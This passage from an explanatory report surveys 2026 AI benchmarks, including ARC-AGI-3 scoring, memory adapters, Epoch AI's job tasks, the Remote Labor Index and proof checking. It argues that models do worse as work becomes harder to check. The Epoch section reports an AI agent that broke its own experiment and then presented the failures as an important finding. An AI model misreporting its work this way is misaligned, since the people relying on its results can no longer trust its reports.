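with a cap slightly above 1. If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 25 scores 64%, and one that takes 40 scores 25%. At 100 actions the score would be 4%, and the test stops the agent there. Later levels count for more than early ones. Thinking is free, so the score measures how much experience of a game the agent needs, not how much computing it uses.

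To set the human baseline, the foundation paid members of the public to play each game once, without preparation. Its announcement says that "humans score 100%", but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this means at least two people solved each game. In the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end. Everyone finished the easiest game, while only two of 14 people finished one of the hardest. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it describes a typical successful player.

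### From under 1% to nearly 100%

When the test came out, the best of the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games by two later models, which did no better. The models usually noticed what a key did but not what it was for. Within six moves of the bucket game, Opus 4.7 had seen the bucket turn and dip, but it never combined the two to copy the picture. GPT-5.5 mistook another unfamiliar game for Breakout. In a third game, Opus 4.7 passed the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking does, kept it, and got stuck on the second level. As with the agents that ran past the coin in CoinRun, early success hid what the model had learned.

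In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard setup and up to 99.9% in a second setup that kept the model's reasoning between moves. By 20 November, several models had scored above 97%. The table shows selected scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model and does not include the setup used.

| Model, 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | ARC-AGI-3 games |
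|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September) | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (October) | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
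| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the puzzles but about 70 points apart on the games. Either some of the puzzle scores come from practice on similar puzzles, or the games require abilities that the puzzles don't, such as exploring. The games' scoring formula also exaggerates differences because it squares the ratio of human actions to the agent's actions. An agent that finishes every level with three times the human number of actions scores only 11%, so part of the jump from under 1% to nearly 100% comes from the formula.

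### The dispute over memory

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two setups at each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to compress long histories.

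| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, extra thinking made almost no difference to Astra's score. Even with the effort set to none, Astra scored far higher than it did at maximum effort without the adapter. This suggests much of the gain came from keeping the game's history available, not only from saved reasoning. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

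In April the foundation had ruled out special aids for official scores because it thought a general intelligence wouldn't need any. It had already seen a Duke University program that helped a model manage its history raise Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but leave it at 0% on another. OpenAI's adapter is more general and contains no advice about the games. The foundation now reports both scores, though it still thinks a future AGI should manage with its own notes.

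MindStudio, a company that sells software for building AI agents, fairly objected that OpenAI's launch chart compared Astra's 99.9% with the scores of older models tested under less favourable conditions. But the adapter seems more suitable for a comparison with people, because a person remembers what they were thinking a move ago. Even 62.7% was far above anything a model had scored in March.

It is harder to tell whether Astra's skill came from training on similar games. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes them difficult to prepare for, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games of the same general kind. Counting actions also doesn't measure what a model learned before it started to play. The run in which Astra scored 99.9% cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid people about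 $13 per game attempted. So the result shows that Astra learns a new game from very little experience of it, which is only part of what makes a learner efficient by Chollet's definition.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a more general worry about Chollet's tests, that they may measure aptitude for only one class of puzzle. The foundation says that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. Players aren't told the goal, but the program detects exactly when they win a level and then shows them the next one, so Astra had to discover a score that already existed. Much of the work people do has no program to detect when it has succeeded.

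### Work that people have to judge

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the output by the standards they would apply to an employee. The best models in October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement.

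In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's style, drew a chart too crowded to read easily. Epoch had removed another chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could already do it, so the average leaves out some work that models do well.

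In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check its own work would not have solved these problems.

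The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) measures how often an AI agent completes real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The best model still falls short of the professional standard on more than half the projects, but this is very fast progress on work that no program can score.

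Some of the early failures had little to do with taste. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, 45.6% of the failures in 2025 involved work below a professional standard and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files. Noticing a missing file takes little judgement, so agents could have gained a good deal on the index just by becoming more reliable.

OpenAI has looked at its own research in a similar way. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated how often its agents finish a task without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

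| Research tasks at OpenAI | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work, March | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work, October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work, March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work, October | 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems, August to October | 79% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models, August to October | 25% |

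OpenAI warned that some of the rise could be due to its researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers interviewed for the study still criticised the agents' judgement about research. They said that people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce important insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

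TASTE, a test by Baig, Joren and Benton from August 2026, isolates this kind of judgement. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing. With so few pairs, guessing would produce a score of 60% or more about once in 25 attempts, so even the best model may have had very little judgement of this kind. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models. Two of them scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

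### Proofs that anyone can check

Meanwhile, AI was solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. The Decoder reported that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. That same month, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Scott Aaronson described both proofs in a blog post and noted that they come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

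The Jacobian conjecture shows how much easier it can be to check an answer than to find one. It implies that a list of polynomial formulas that passes a certain algebraic test never turns two different inputs into the same output. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown this to be false in three or more dimensions. A mathematician can verify the counterexample by working through the algebra of the test and substituting two inputs that give the same output. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that this check is extremely quick, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the formulas.

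Such checks supply a reward during training and expose failed attempts while the model works on a problem. They also limit the damage from errors. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results on 6 October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. By contrast, a poor judgement about which research project to fund might not come to light for years.

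### Is checkability the explanation?

GPT-6 Astra's results show the pattern clearly. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for the model, reports its results on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems with definite answers.

| Test | What decides whether the work is good | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | The game's program | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Comparison with a known answer | 98% |
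| Epoch AI's tasks, October | Staff with a list of requirements | 65% of requirements |
| Remote Labor Index | Comparison with a professional's work | About 21% |

The scores fall as the work becomes harder to check, as the earlier training experiments on checkable problems might suggest. An older result from a single field looks similar. In December 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*, GPT-5.2 solved 77% of olympiad-style science questions but only 25% of open-ended research tasks. But these tests also differ in length and in how much an agent has to remember and see.

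Models succeed less often on longer tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a range of tasks and estimated the task length, in expert time, at which a model succeeds half the time. This was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and the figure for the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's agents also do worse on tasks of four to eight hours than on shorter ones.

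Length cannot explain the results on TASTE, though, where a model only reads two proposals and chooses one. Agents can also work for a long time if something checks their work. Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that dozens of agents, under one researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A proof checker divides a job into small steps and rejects a bad one immediately, but an early mistake in a freelance design project can go unnoticed until a client opens the finished file. Long tasks may therefore be hard partly because nobody checks them along the way.

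One comparison comes close to a controlled experiment on memory. Astra played the same ARC-AGI-3 games under the same scoring at the same effort, and better use of its history raised its score from 62.7% to 98.6%. Much of its remaining shortfall had therefore come from what it could carry from one move to the next. Before September, people could have attributed low scores on ARC-AGI-3 to models not being told the goal. Memory limits could also explain some failures in long office tasks, but Epoch's test and the Remote Labor Index did not vary memory separately.

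The evidence is mixed on whether perception is the problem. Opus 4.6 could almost complete one game with Duke's program but not at all without it, so it could evidently perceive the board well enough in that game. But ARC Prize (2026) reported that Tufa Labs, which won the foundation's June contest with a small open model, gave much of the credit to the model's ability to process images as well as text. Fable 5.1's crowded chart could reflect poor perception of the page or poor judgment about what a reader needs. Perception can't be the problem in TASTE, which involves only text.

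How easily a task can be checked doesn't predict success on its own either. OpenAI's agents did worst on tasks involving code for running a model, even though it is fairly easy to test whether such code works and how fast it is. GPT-6 Astra's record is also uneven across fields that have good checks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found it ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but behind in software.

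In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. In that paper's method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had a number to improve and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to try out ideas. Their best attempt achieved 15% of the gain produced by the human researchers' method.

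The agents failed to match the method even though its benefit was measurable, probably because testing each idea meant training a model. Lean can check a line of a proof with little computing, so an agent can make thousands of bad guesses and still succeed without good judgement. When each guess takes hours of computing, the agent has to choose well which ideas to try, and on the evidence of TASTE and Epoch's research tasks, models are still poor at that. This would also explain why models can produce proofs but write weak research proposals.
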